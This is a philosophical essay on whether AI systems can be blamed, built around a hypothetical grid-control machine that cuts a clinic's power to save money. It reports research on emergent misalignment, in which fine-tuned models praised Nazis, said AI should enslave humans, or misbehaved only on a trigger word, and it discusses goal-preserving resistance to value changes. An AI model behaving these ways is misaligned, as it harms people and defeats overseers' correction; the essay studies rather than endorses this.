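This is a stronger requirement than having a goal. Low costs matter to the grid machine in the sense that it acts to achieve them, but it has no view about what sort of controller it wants to be. A human manager who realises that she let three people die to save $40,000 may feel that she is not the person she thought she was. The machine can record the same facts, but it has no such self-image to lose.

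Vallor and Vierkant connect caring with the purpose of blame. They favour a theory, developed by Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, on which people hold each other responsible partly to become more responsible in future. Being a responsible agent is more like a skill than a fixed trait, because it takes continual practice. When people harm others, they learn from the resentment and hurt that follow because these reactions affect them. Someone who abuses their power, for example, risks shame, guilt and exclusion.

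A machine can seriously harm people without being vulnerable to comparable harm from them. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. They think it explains what is distinctive about responsibility for autonomous systems better than the usual worries about knowledge and control, since people often lack knowledge and control too.

They illustrate this with two misdiagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In one case a doctor makes the mistake and can't say why, even in hindsight. The doctor still has to answer to the patient, and the patient's sense of betrayal may make the doctor more careful. In the other case an AI system makes the mistake. A medical professional checks samples of its results and works alongside engineers and data scientists, but none of them meets the patients. It isn't clear which of them, if any, has to answer to the patient. But if a single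 medic had invented, built and deployed the system, the medic would plainly have to answer, even without knowing why the system went wrong.

The gap therefore arises partly from how organisations divide up work. Putting a person in front of the victims doesn't always close it. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces a stranded passenger after automated systems have cancelled and rebooked the flight. The passenger is angry at the desk agent, but both know that the desk agent didn't cause the problem and can do almost nothing about it.

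A grid controller with more foresight might protect the clinic because public anger could lead the city to disconnect the controller, which would stop it from cutting costs. The families would then have some power over it. But it would treat their anger as one more threat to its plans, whereas the doctor can take the patient's pain as a reason to be more careful.

The vulnerability gap explains why resentment does so little to improve a machine, but it doesn't follow that the resentment is misplaced. A dictator who controls the courts and despises his subjects' opinions is almost invulnerable to their anger, yet they are right to resent him. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that he is still a human being who might one day feel ashamed. But then what matters is whether moral criticism could ever affect him, even if he is well protected now.

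### Guilt in companies and machines

If blame is fitting only for agents that can feel guilty, companies are in the same position as machines. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a company can have a state which does everything that guilt needs to do in a moral agent. They first list what usually goes with guilt:

- a belief that one is to blame for something bad
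- attention to what one did
- sadness and regret
- readiness to compensate the victims and accept harsh treatment
- a disposition to change one's ways

These reactions also have to be at least partly direct. An agent that apologises only to protect its reputation isn't showing guilt.

Their example is an invented chemical company called Acme. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and a preliminary investigation suggests the accusation may be true. The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts preparing for an expensive cleanup of the river. It does this because its policy is to make amends when it is responsible for harm. All of this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme was innocent,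 so the guilt, if that is what it is, belongs to the company.

Björnsson and Hess argue that an agent with the right motives and awareness is a fitting object of indignation whether or not it feels pain. They are answering the objection that guilt hurts and a company feels nothing. They add that pain matters to indignant people because it is disruptive and the wrongdoer wants to avoid it. A company that has to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and commitments, which is also disruptive and unwelcome.

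Their conclusion depends on the claim that a company can have beliefs and desires because it has states that play the same role. If so, they argue, it can have an equivalent of guilt for the same reason. They accept that some readers will find corporate guilt so implausible that those readers will also reject the idea that companies have beliefs.

Sepinwall argues that it makes no sense to blame companies, because guilt requires feelings and companies have none. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, she says that blaming someone produces horrible sensations in them, such as a sinking feeling in the stomach, and that blame seems to require a target that can feel bad. She also argues, much as Véliz does, that to tell right from wrong, an agent has to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of an act, which requires having felt something similar before.

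Shoemaker grants that a company can have an equivalent of guilt, but thinks that when we blame someone angrily, we demand remorse. He infers this from what makes people stop being angry. In psychological studies, sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. Apologies and compensation help mainly because they are signs of remorse, and people tend to withdraw their forgiveness if they discover that an apology was fake. On his account, remorse means going over what you did from the victim's point of view and being pained by it. A company can apologise and pay compensation, but it can't feel remorse in this sense.

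He concludes that a company can be answerable without being accountable. Its critics can demand its reasons, disapprove of its decisions and protest until it changes them, but in their anger they want something it can't give. The response to the oil spill fits this view. Many people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt small-business owners instead.

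Engineers could build something like Acme's guilt into the grid machine. Suppose that after any death, the machine checks whether it could have prevented the death at a reasonable cost. If it could have, it stops looking for savings until it has found the fault in its planning, raises the weight it gives to lives, and pays compensation from its own budget. Suppose it does this even when nobody is watching and no fine is likely. Its reaction would then be direct in the way Björnsson and Hess require. The original machine has no such reaction, so even if they are right, their argument applies only to the modified machine.

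Shoemaker would say that the improved machine still feels no remorse. He thinks there may be no fact about whether a company's apology is sincere, because the company has no feelings for the apology to express or hide. A machine differs from a company because engineers could find out from its records whether it apologised because it had found itself at fault or because it predicted a lawsuit. That is at least part of what people want to know when they ask whether an apology is sincere. Shoemaker allows that sincerity might matter more than the feeling. If so, a company could show its sincerity by setting up a costly response that started automatically whenever it did wrong, and the company would then be accountable to some degree. The improved grid machine seems to meet that condition.

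Some people feel no remorse either. Shoemaker discusses a slaveholder who is merely amused by the anger of the man he has enslaved. The anger seems fully justified, although it has no effect. Shoemaker replies that this is blame as protest, and that we would feel it had achieved much more if it moved the slaveholder to horrified remorse. That is true, but an emotion can fit its object without achieving all we could hope for, just as grief fits a death although it brings nobody back.

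The slaveholder example shows that blame can be fitting when a wrongdoer feels no remorse. It doesn't settle whether blame can be fitting when a wrongdoer is incapable of remorse, because the slaveholder may only be refusing to see what he has done. Shoemaker thinks that disdain is fitting towards someone who is incapable of remorse, such as a psychopath, but that anger is not. Talbert's defence of resenting psychopaths implies that anger is fitting, so philosophers disagree about the human cases that are most like machines.

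### Evidence about AI systems

Whether any machine is conscious is a different question from whether responsibility requires consciousness. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, then whether machines are conscious doesn't affect whether they are moral agents. Véliz allows that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but only if they became sentient. Recent research on AI consciousness and welfare could show whether a machine meets her condition, but not whether the condition is correct.

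Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have developed a way to look for consciousness in AI systems by checking for features that scientific theories associate with it. One such feature is a mechanism that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. Finding this mechanism in a machine is good evidence of consciousness only if the theory behind it is correct. Björnsson and Hess point out that a large company also circulates information widely among its board, managers and staff. They regard this as a counterpart of what consciousness does, but one that need not involve any experience.

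Other evidence comes from how models behave. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks in tests and showed apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. The company then let the model end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether the model had any moral status. Stable preferences like these are some evidence that things matter to a model the way low costs matter to the grid machine. They are much weaker evidence that it feels anything, since a model trained on human writing could learn to express distress without feeling any.

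Asking language models whether they have feelings doesn't help much. Vallor and Vierkant note that the models often make things up when asked to explain their own mistakes. People do this too, but we have other reasons for thinking that people have feelings.

Proof that a machine could suffer would remove Sparrow's objection to punishing it, but it wouldn't make the machine blameworthy. Mice can suffer, and nobody holds them morally responsible for what they eat. Véliz says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be necessary. Still, if the grid machine could suffer but wasn't to blame for the deaths, its engineers would need a good reason to retrain it in a way that hurt it, and they couldn't justify the pain by saying the machine deserved it.

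## Are a machine's aims its own, and which thing has them?

Even if a machine could understand the families' complaint and feel guilty about the deaths, blaming it might seem unfair, because it never chose to care only about money. Its makers or its training gave it that aim. Unlike in most human cases, it also isn't obvious what the families would be blaming, since one trained network can run thousands of conversations at once.

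### The argument from design

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that a computer is never a moral agent on its own, because it carries the intentions of the people who design and use it. Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson thinks the same is true of a program that learns. A program released to break into computers may learn the best way into each one, but it learns as its designer programmed it to. The designer and the user took a risk with something they could not fully predict, and they act together with the program.

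The comparison fits the careless makers, whose grid machine did exactly what they specified, but it fits the careful makers less well. The careful makers' intentions explain why the city has a grid machine, but not why the machine gives no weight to lives, since they intended the opposite.

Johnson also argues that computers lack the freedom that moral agency requires. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand, but only John shoots her. Johnson says that only John formed an intention to act, and that this intention came from his freedom. Some computers may not be deterministic, but we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way humans are. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. It is also odd that the difference between a murderer and an innocent man should have nothing to do with their beliefs or desires.

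Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out that whenever a critic names a capacity robots lack, engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. So they grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

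The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two equally talented colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works at philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more to her. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds now work in the same way. If he is right, whether someone is autonomous depends partly on their history.

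Beth lost values that she already had, whereas a new robot has none to lose. Mele covers this possibility by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot get rid of. He calls such values compelled, and Hakli and Mäkelä say that a robot's basic aims are compelled too. They don't think learning changes this, because a robot needs an objective before it can learn anything, and its engineers have to supply it. They defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Courtenage also excuses machines in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), arguing that designers fix the beliefs and desires behind their choices.

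### Two manipulation arguments

Philosophers usually discuss manipulated people to ask whether anyone could be responsible in a deterministic universe. The best-known argument, by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Mr White for personal gain. Plum reasons selfishly but rationally, endorses his own desire, and would have acted differently given good enough reasons.

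1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum decides, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he will kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

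Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not to blame in the first case. No difference between one case and the next seems large enough to make him responsible, so he is not to blame in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks this is because causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. He means the kind of blame that people deserve simply because of what they did, whether or not blaming them does any good.

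We can build a similar series of cases for the grid machine. In the first, a technician sets the weight of a death to zero just before the machine decides. In the second, engineers wrote the zero into the machine when they built it. In the third, they rewarded it only for savings until it ignored everything else. In the fourth, careful makers trained it to be safe, but it ended up with a zero weight by accident. If the machine is not to blame in the first case, and no step from one case to the next makes an important difference, it is not to blame in the fourth.

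The first step is doubtful if the criticism is that the machine is callous, because a zero that lasts one minute is not a settled feature of it. Pereboom guards against this objection by making Plum a man who is often selfish anyway.

The argument also excuses too much for Hakli and Mäkelä's purposes. If it works and determinism is true, a human manager who lets the patients die is excused along with the machine. Someone who wants to excuse only the machine has to find an important difference somewhere in the series, but Pereboom's argument depends on there being none.

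Mele's zygote argument removes the gradual steps. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She puts together a zygote, atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will think carefully, decide to do something and thereby bring about the event. Ernie has excellent self-control, and nobody interferes with him after Diana creates the zygote. The argument then has three steps:

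1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. There is no relevant difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything.

Mele regards this as a serious challenge but does not commit himself to the conclusion.

A machine version can start with the random numbers that engineers usually put into a neural network before training it. A computer generates these from a single number called a seed. Suppose a malicious engineer can calculate the result of every seed, and she chooses 4172 because the machine it produces will cut off a particular clinic three years later. In another city with an identical grid, an engineer who can't do this happens to choose 4172 too. The same training then produces the same machine, which makes the same decision.

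The two machines are identical in every part, so if the first engineer's plan excuses her machine, it is hard to see why the second is to blame. We could conclude that neither is to blame, or that the plan matters only when we judge the engineer.

### Nobody chooses their upbringing

One reply to the argument from design is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only a particular kind of determination is a problem, the kind that leaves an agent with aims it did not arrange to have and can't get rid of. They add that these aims don't have to come from another agent.

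That addition weakens their case. Few people chose to dislike pain or to love their children, and few could stop if they tried. If these attitudes are compelled too, compulsion doesn't distinguish machines from people.

Defenders of responsibility have two main ways to answer manipulation arguments. The philosopher Michael McKenna takes what he calls a hard line, starting from the ordinary man in Pereboom's fourth case, whom most people would blame, and working back towards the first. The alternative is to find a difference between manipulated people and ordinary ones. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) applies several replies of these kinds to machines and argues that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. But some theories put much tighter limits than others on how engineers could build one.

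A machine's aims may differ from a person's in being deliberately designed, but that by itself does not seem to reduce blame. Suppose two ruthless men had exactly the same childhood, except that one's father wanted a ruthless son and the other's never thought about it. The first father is worse than the second, but the sons are equally ruthless, and it would be strange to blame the first son less because his father intended the result.

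Continuing control seems to matter more. If a technician watches every decision the grid machine makes and resets its goals whenever she dislikes the result, we learn more about her than about the machine from its conduct. A designer may remain responsible even without such control. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that designers keep a strong moral responsibility even for a learning agent that can modify all its own rules. The designer's responsibility doesn't by itself excuse the agent.

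Another possible difference is that people can revise their aims. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot.

The grid machine could not change in this way. It has one goal, so it would judge any proposed change to that goal by whether the change cut costs. Bostrom has argued that most agents have a reason to protect their goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. The mercenary could change because the killing offended other feelings he had. A machine with several values that sometimes conflicted could do something similar, so the ability to revise one's aims separates people from the grid machine but not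 necessarily from every machine. It is also unclear whether blame requires this ability, since some fanatics can no longer question their cause and few people excuse them for that reason.

The AI company Anthropic hopes that its model Claude will examine the values it is trained on, endorse them and hold them as its own. Anthropic set out these values, along with a character for Claude, in a constitution published in January 2026. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this constitution as the basis of the company's approach to training. Anthropic points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It also accepts that Claude's agreement is not strong evidence that the constitution is right, because it trains Claude on the document.

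Beth's case raises the same difficulty. She approves of her new values partly because the brainwashers also changed the values she judges them by. A model's endorsement of its values therefore can't prove that they are its own. The model would give better evidence by finding good objections to what its makers had taught it and changing its mind because of them. Under the constitution, Claude is encouraged to disagree but should not undermine human efforts to oversee and correct AI. It may therefore object to a change in its values but should not resist it. That is a sensible precaution while nobody can reliably check a model's values, but it leaves the makers with some continuing control that parents of adults don't have.

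Still, none of this shows that the values belong to Anthropic rather than Claude. Someone whose parents taught them to be honest may value honesty all their life, and we wouldn't say that the value is really their parents'.

### Aims that nobody intended

The argument from design assumes that makers give a machine its aims. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe training that produced behaviour nobody had intended. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, with no warning or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of this kind.

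The researchers also asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

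They also trained models on three other sets of examples for comparison:

- secure code
- compliance with harmful requests
- the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class

None of these had a similar effect, so the flawed code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the apparent intent behind the examples, which was to harm a user who had asked for help.

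Later experiments produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. It also appeared in a model that had never had the usual safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour in four unrelated areas shares a structure that was in the network before the harmful training. One explanation it considers is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about what sort of author wrote them. Code that secretly harms users suggests a malicious author, and a model that learns to imitate such an author would do so on other subjects too.

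Nobody designed these models to praise Nazis, so a designer's plan can't excuse them. But the models didn't choose their new dispositions either. They are a little like Beth would be if her brainwashers had meant only to change her working hours and had accidentally made her cruel. An accidental aim isn't really the makers' aim, but we still need a reason to call it the machine's own.

Emergent misalignment is less settled than the grid machine's aim of cutting costs. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless. They report that other researchers greatly reduced the effect with a small amount of further training on harmless examples. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a user's message contained a particular trigger word. If the same network gives cruel answers to one user and kind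 answers to another, we have to ask whether the network itself is cruel or whether only something it produces is.

### What would the families be blaming?

Suppose the city replaces the grid machine with an agent based on a language model. It reads reports, writes plans and controls the switches. One night it cuts off the clinic's power to save $40,000. The families might blame the trained network, which the company also uses for thousands of other customers. Or they might blame the copy that was running that night, or the character that the copy presented.

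Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He prefers to identify this agent with the thread, a series of running copies of the model in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he doesn't think the agent is the network, because a network is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires. He also doesn't think the agent is a piece of hardware, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

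Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticises Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of conversations with LLMs and leaving out experience. But the mechanics matter for blame, because they determine whether the thing that receives the families' complaint is the thing that cut off the power.

In an influential 2023 account, Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as playing roles. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object and answer questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, so it seems never to have settled on one. Similarly, the agent that cut off the clinic might be playing the role of a callous controller without being one.

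But an actor who plays a murderer has their own aims and knows that the knife is a prop. The agent's switches are real, and the network may have no aims apart from those of the roles it plays. If it has none, the families have no actor behind the character to blame instead.

Beckmann and Butlin think that role-play accounts underestimate the continuity within a conversation. For example, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, and it then influenced each word until the line ended with "rabbit". This is a lot like an intention, though Johnson would deny that it came from freedom.

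If a company switches to a different network halfway through the line, the new network can read the words so far but doesn't receive the plan to end on "rabbit", so it may finish the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin infer that such a conversation has two minds in succession, so among the existing candidates they favour the running copy over the thread. Similarly, a new network that took over the grid conversation after the power cut could read that the clinic had lost power, but it would not have planned the cut.

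They also take characters seriously as candidates. In a small experiment, they used a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted from its usual helpful assistant character and begun to present itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored internal states from the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant character. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift and a "language model" every time with it. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a character can depend on internal states as well as on the words in the conversation.

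A change of character doesn't necessarily create a new individual. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. Friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories and is usually considered the same person. Similarly, a model whose character changes during a conversation can still use the internal states it formed earlier, which is a good reason to treat it as the same thing.

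Teams of agents raise a further problem. Suppose one agent predicts the deaths, a second chooses the cheapest plan without seeing the prediction, and a third approves it after checking only the budget. No single agent both knows about the deaths and decides to cause them. List would ask whether the team as a whole can make moral judgements and act on them. Hakli and Mäkelä are doubtful even about human groups, because the members give the group its purpose and control everything it does. They also argue that a team of humans and machines can't be responsible as a unit, and that machines can't share the responsibility if they aren't moral agents.

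Philosophers also disagree about how many agents such a team contains. When all three members are copies of one network playing the same character, the team has three minds if each running copy is a mind. But Beckmann and Butlin think it is also a serious possibility that the mind consists of whatever mechanisms in the network produce that character, in which case the team has only one mind.

### A complaint the next morning

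Suppose the daughter of one of the patients writes to the grid agent the next morning to demand an explanation. Whether her complaint reaches the thing that acted depends on what the company did overnight.

| What the company did | Same network? | Same running copy? | Same character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued the conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Started a new copy with the same prompt | Yes | No | Probably |
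| Retrained the network to value lives and gave it the old conversation | No | No | Probably not |
| Added an instruction to the old conversation to put patients first | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

If the company continued the conversation, the daughter is addressing the thing that made the decision. This is still plausible if the conversation has moved to another server, because the new server usually rebuilds the internal states from the text, and if it runs the same network, they are almost identical to the originals.

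A new copy has no memory of the night. It could read the records and apologise, but it would be apologising for something another copy did. But if the network itself gives no weight to lives, the new copy is as callous as the old one.

The retrained network can read the whole conversation, including the decision to cut the power. On Chalmers's view, the daughter is still talking to the same thing because the thread continues, but on Beckmann and Butlin's account of running copies, the copy that made the decision is gone. The retrained agent resembles a reformed criminal in some ways, but criminals usually reform partly through their own reflection, whereas engineers changed the agent from outside.

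The added instruction is the hardest case. If one sentence is enough to make the agent protect the clinic, its indifference may have come from the original prompt's instruction to minimise cost. Engineers could check by rerunning the decision with many different prompts. If the agent cut off the clinic only when instructed to ignore everything except cost, the person who wrote the prompt would be the better target for criticism. If it did so under almost every prompt, the indifference would belong to the network.

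In that case, thousands of other copies would share the indifference, including copies that correct homework. Any of them might have cut off the clinic if it had been controlling the grid. But we don't blame a manager for deaths in another city merely because she would have made the same decision there, even if we think just as badly of her character. So the families could call all the copies callous, but only the copy that cut the power would be to blame for the deaths, and it may have stopped running before anyone complained.

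## Can a machine that cares nothing for people have a reason to care?

When the families blame the machine for cutting off the clinic, they seem to imply that it had a good reason not to, most obviously that three people would probably die. But the machine's only motive is to cut costs, and some philosophers think that something can be a reason for an agent only if it connects with what the agent already wants or values.

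### Reasons and motives

The best-known defence of this view is Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. In one example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong, because petrol won't give him what he wants. His reasons depend on his motives and the facts, not on what he believes. Williams calls reasons of this kind internal. An external reason would be one that an agent has whatever its motives are.

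On Williams's view, an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from its existing motives could lead it to do so. Those motives include loyalties, emotional habits, long-term projects and ways of evaluating things, and they need not be selfish. Deliberation includes finding the means to an end, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. Vividly imagining an outcome may also give someone a desire for it or remove one. So people can have reasons they haven't noticed.

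Williams takes his example of a supposed external reason from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however carefully he thought it over. His family might still say there is a reason for him to join.

Williams argues that the family would be wrong. If something is a reason for Owen, he must be able to act for that reason, and only something that motivates him can explain what he does. So he would have to come to believe his family's claim, and that belief would have to give him a new motive. A rousing speech might achieve that, but the family's claim is true only if Owen would gain the motive by deliberating correctly. Deliberation has to start from the motives he already has. If it could lead him from those to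 a motive for joining the army, he had an internal reason all along, and if it couldn't, Williams sees no way for the family's claim to be true. He thinks people who make such claims are suggesting that the other person is irrational, and that the claims get their force from this suggestion, which he calls "bluff".

### Two grid machines

The grid machine could have an internal reason to keep the clinic's power on. Suppose the city has just introduced a $50,000 fine for any power cut that kills someone, enough to outweigh the saving, but the machine hasn't received the notice. The machine then has a reason to keep the power on without knowing it, just as the man has a reason to leave the petrol alone.

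But this reason is about money. It would disappear if the city abolished the fine, and a machine that overlooked it would be inefficient, not callous. Without a fine or some similar cost, no amount of deliberation would lead the original machine from cheap electricity to concern for the patients, even if it reasoned without mistakes. Williams similarly argues that the trouble with selfish people is not usually that they are irrational.

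Now suppose another grid machine never sends current down a line while an engineer is repairing it, because it counts an engineer's death as a cost of $1 million. It gives patients' deaths no weight. Whether it has an internal reason to protect the clinic depends on why engineers matter to it. If they matter because they are expensive to replace, it is no closer to caring about patients than the original machine is. But if they matter because its switching could kill them, its switching could kill patients too, and it has failed to apply its own concern consistently. If it had, it would have counted the 2.7 expected deaths as a cost of $2.7 million and kept the power on.

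The makers could test the machine by putting other people at risk whose deaths would cost the company nothing, such as a volunteer or a trespasser. If the machine protected them too, it would probably have a motive that could lead it to care about the patients.

Many cases would be less clear. Williams accepts that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and conversion, and he doesn't think a theory of reasons should invent one. A language model trained on human writing may have many loosely connected dispositions to judge things good or bad, and it may be hard to say what it could conclude from them. Retraining is easier to classify. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, says that if nobody could reason a wrongdoer into seeing the point, blame could change the wrongdoer's mind only as a pill or a blow to the head could. Engineers who reset the original machine's weights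 overnight would be changing it in this way, not persuading it.

### Can blame supply the missing reason?

People often blame someone who seems to have had no motive to act better. *Blame Without Reasons* (Ng, 2022) describes the difficulty this creates for Williams. If blame implies that its target had a reason to act otherwise, and reasons depend on motives, then blame is appropriate much less often than people think.

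Williams responded in a later essay, "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame", that most people want the respect of those they respect. Blame can appeal to this wish and so give someone a reason they didn't have before. Williams called this kind of blame "proleptic", meaning that it treats something as already true in a way that may help to make it true.

In *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, Tsai (2017) describes a man who barges into a colleague's office without knocking. He doesn't value privacy, but he values the colleague's good opinion. When the colleague blames him, he sees that he will lose it unless he changes, which gives him an internal reason to knock. In time, he may come to care about privacy for its own sake. Similarly, parents may lend the car to a teenager they don't fully trust and say "I trust you", hoping to make the teenager trustworthy.

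The colleague's blame involves a fiction, because it implies that the man already had a reason to knock when he barged in, and on Williams's view he may not have had one. Tsai contrasts blame with advice, which can create a reason without misrepresenting anything because advice is about what to do next.

For blame to work like this, its target has to care about somebody's opinion. Tsai describes a "hard case", a person who cares about neither the moral issue nor what anyone thinks of him, and doubts that blame can work on him. The original grid machine is a hard case. It might respond to public anger that threatened its budget, but then the anger would work like a fine. Bagley calls such blame punitive and illustrates it with a scene from the film *The Big Lebowski*, in which Walter Sobchak smashes up a car to teach a boy that it is a bad idea to steal from him, without minding whether the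 boy understands why stealing is wrong.

Some machines may have something closer to a wish for respect. AI companies commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and this might lead a model to aim at approval. But Williams meant the wish to be respected by people one respects. A model that wanted approval from everyone would be moved as much by shareholders complaining about a lost saving as by families complaining about a death. To have the disposition Williams described, it would have to give some people's criticism more weight because it thought well of their judgement, even when they had no influence over its ratings or training.

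Even then, the families might not get what they want. Bagley compares Williams's idea to a student who wears the school colours to avoid disappointing the star quarterback. The student has a reason to conform, but that reason doesn't depend on whether the quarterback's expectations are justified. Similarly, a machine that protected patients to keep the families' good opinion would be acting for a reason unrelated to the value of the patients' lives.

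Bagley's example of a deeper kind of blame comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox, who once had a mistress, refuses to let his wife's sister spend a night in his house because she has a lover. His wife Margaret is furious and tells him not to repent but to see that he has done what her sister did. An apology made only to keep the peace would be worthless to her.

Bagley thinks that angry blame like Margaret's makes sense only under fairly narrow conditions. If nothing in a wrongdoer's values could lead him to see the point, it is demeaning to keep wanting him to see it, and contempt or rejection is a better response. If he would see the point as soon as he thought clearly, he needs correction rather than hostility. Anger fits a wrongdoer whose values would let him soundly reach either conclusion, and it presses him towards one of them.

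Suppose a grid machine valued each life at $1 million but lost two zeros in its arithmetic, counted each death as $10,000, and so cut the power. It would only need correcting. The original machine would deserve contempt at most. An agent with several values and no fixed ranking of them might be a fitting target for anger. Suppose its operators had it think through the clinic decision 100 times, and it decided to protect the patients 60 times. Its values might have left the question open, or its output might have varied at random. To find out, the operators would have to check whether its conclusion in each run followed from the considerations it had weighed.

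### Harman's visitors from space

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; Spanish translation, Harman, 2015), the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an action just because it would hurt a human. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies, and we might have to destroy them.

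His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. To say that someone morally ought not to do something, or that it would be wrong of them, implies that they have a reason not to do it.
2. An agent's reasons come from its goals, desires or intentions.
3. The beings have no goals, desires or intentions that count against harming humans.
4. So they have no reason not to harm humans.
5. So it is a mistake to say that they ought not to harm humans, or that it would be wrong of them.

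Harman calls judgements like those in the first premise "inner judgements", and the argument doesn't affect other kinds of moral judgement. He accepts that an agent can be evil, that what it did was wrong, and that it is terrible that such things happen. He denies only that it was wrong *of the agent* to do it. If he is right, the families can call the power cut a wrong act and the machine an enemy, but they can't say that the machine morally ought to have kept the power on.

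He also argues that such a judgement means roughly that, given certain considerations and motivating attitudes, the agent has the best reasons to do a particular act. The speaker usually shares these attitudes with both the agent and the audience. The families share no relevant attitude with the grid machine. If they used the machine's attitude instead, they would have to conclude that it ought to have cut the power.

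Harman supports his first premise with examples of what sounds odd. He thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, because moral considerations seem to have been unable to move Hitler. He doesn't think the size of the crime explains the oddness, since Stalin also had millions of people killed. It sounds less odd to say that Stalin ought not to have done it if we imagine, as an admirer might, that he acted reluctantly and in anguish to prevent an even greater disaster. Harman's explanation is that we are then imagining someone whom moral considerations could have moved.

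Many people will find nothing odd in the remark about Hitler. For those who do, Lomasky offers a different explanation in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, which is that the remark sounds odd because it is pointless, though it can still be true. Harman also describes a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has orders to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. Telling such a man that he ought not to kill is usually pointless, because he will only sneer. But he would understand and agree if someone told him "You ought to kill Ortcutt, it's your job", and if that remark makes sense, its opposite should too.

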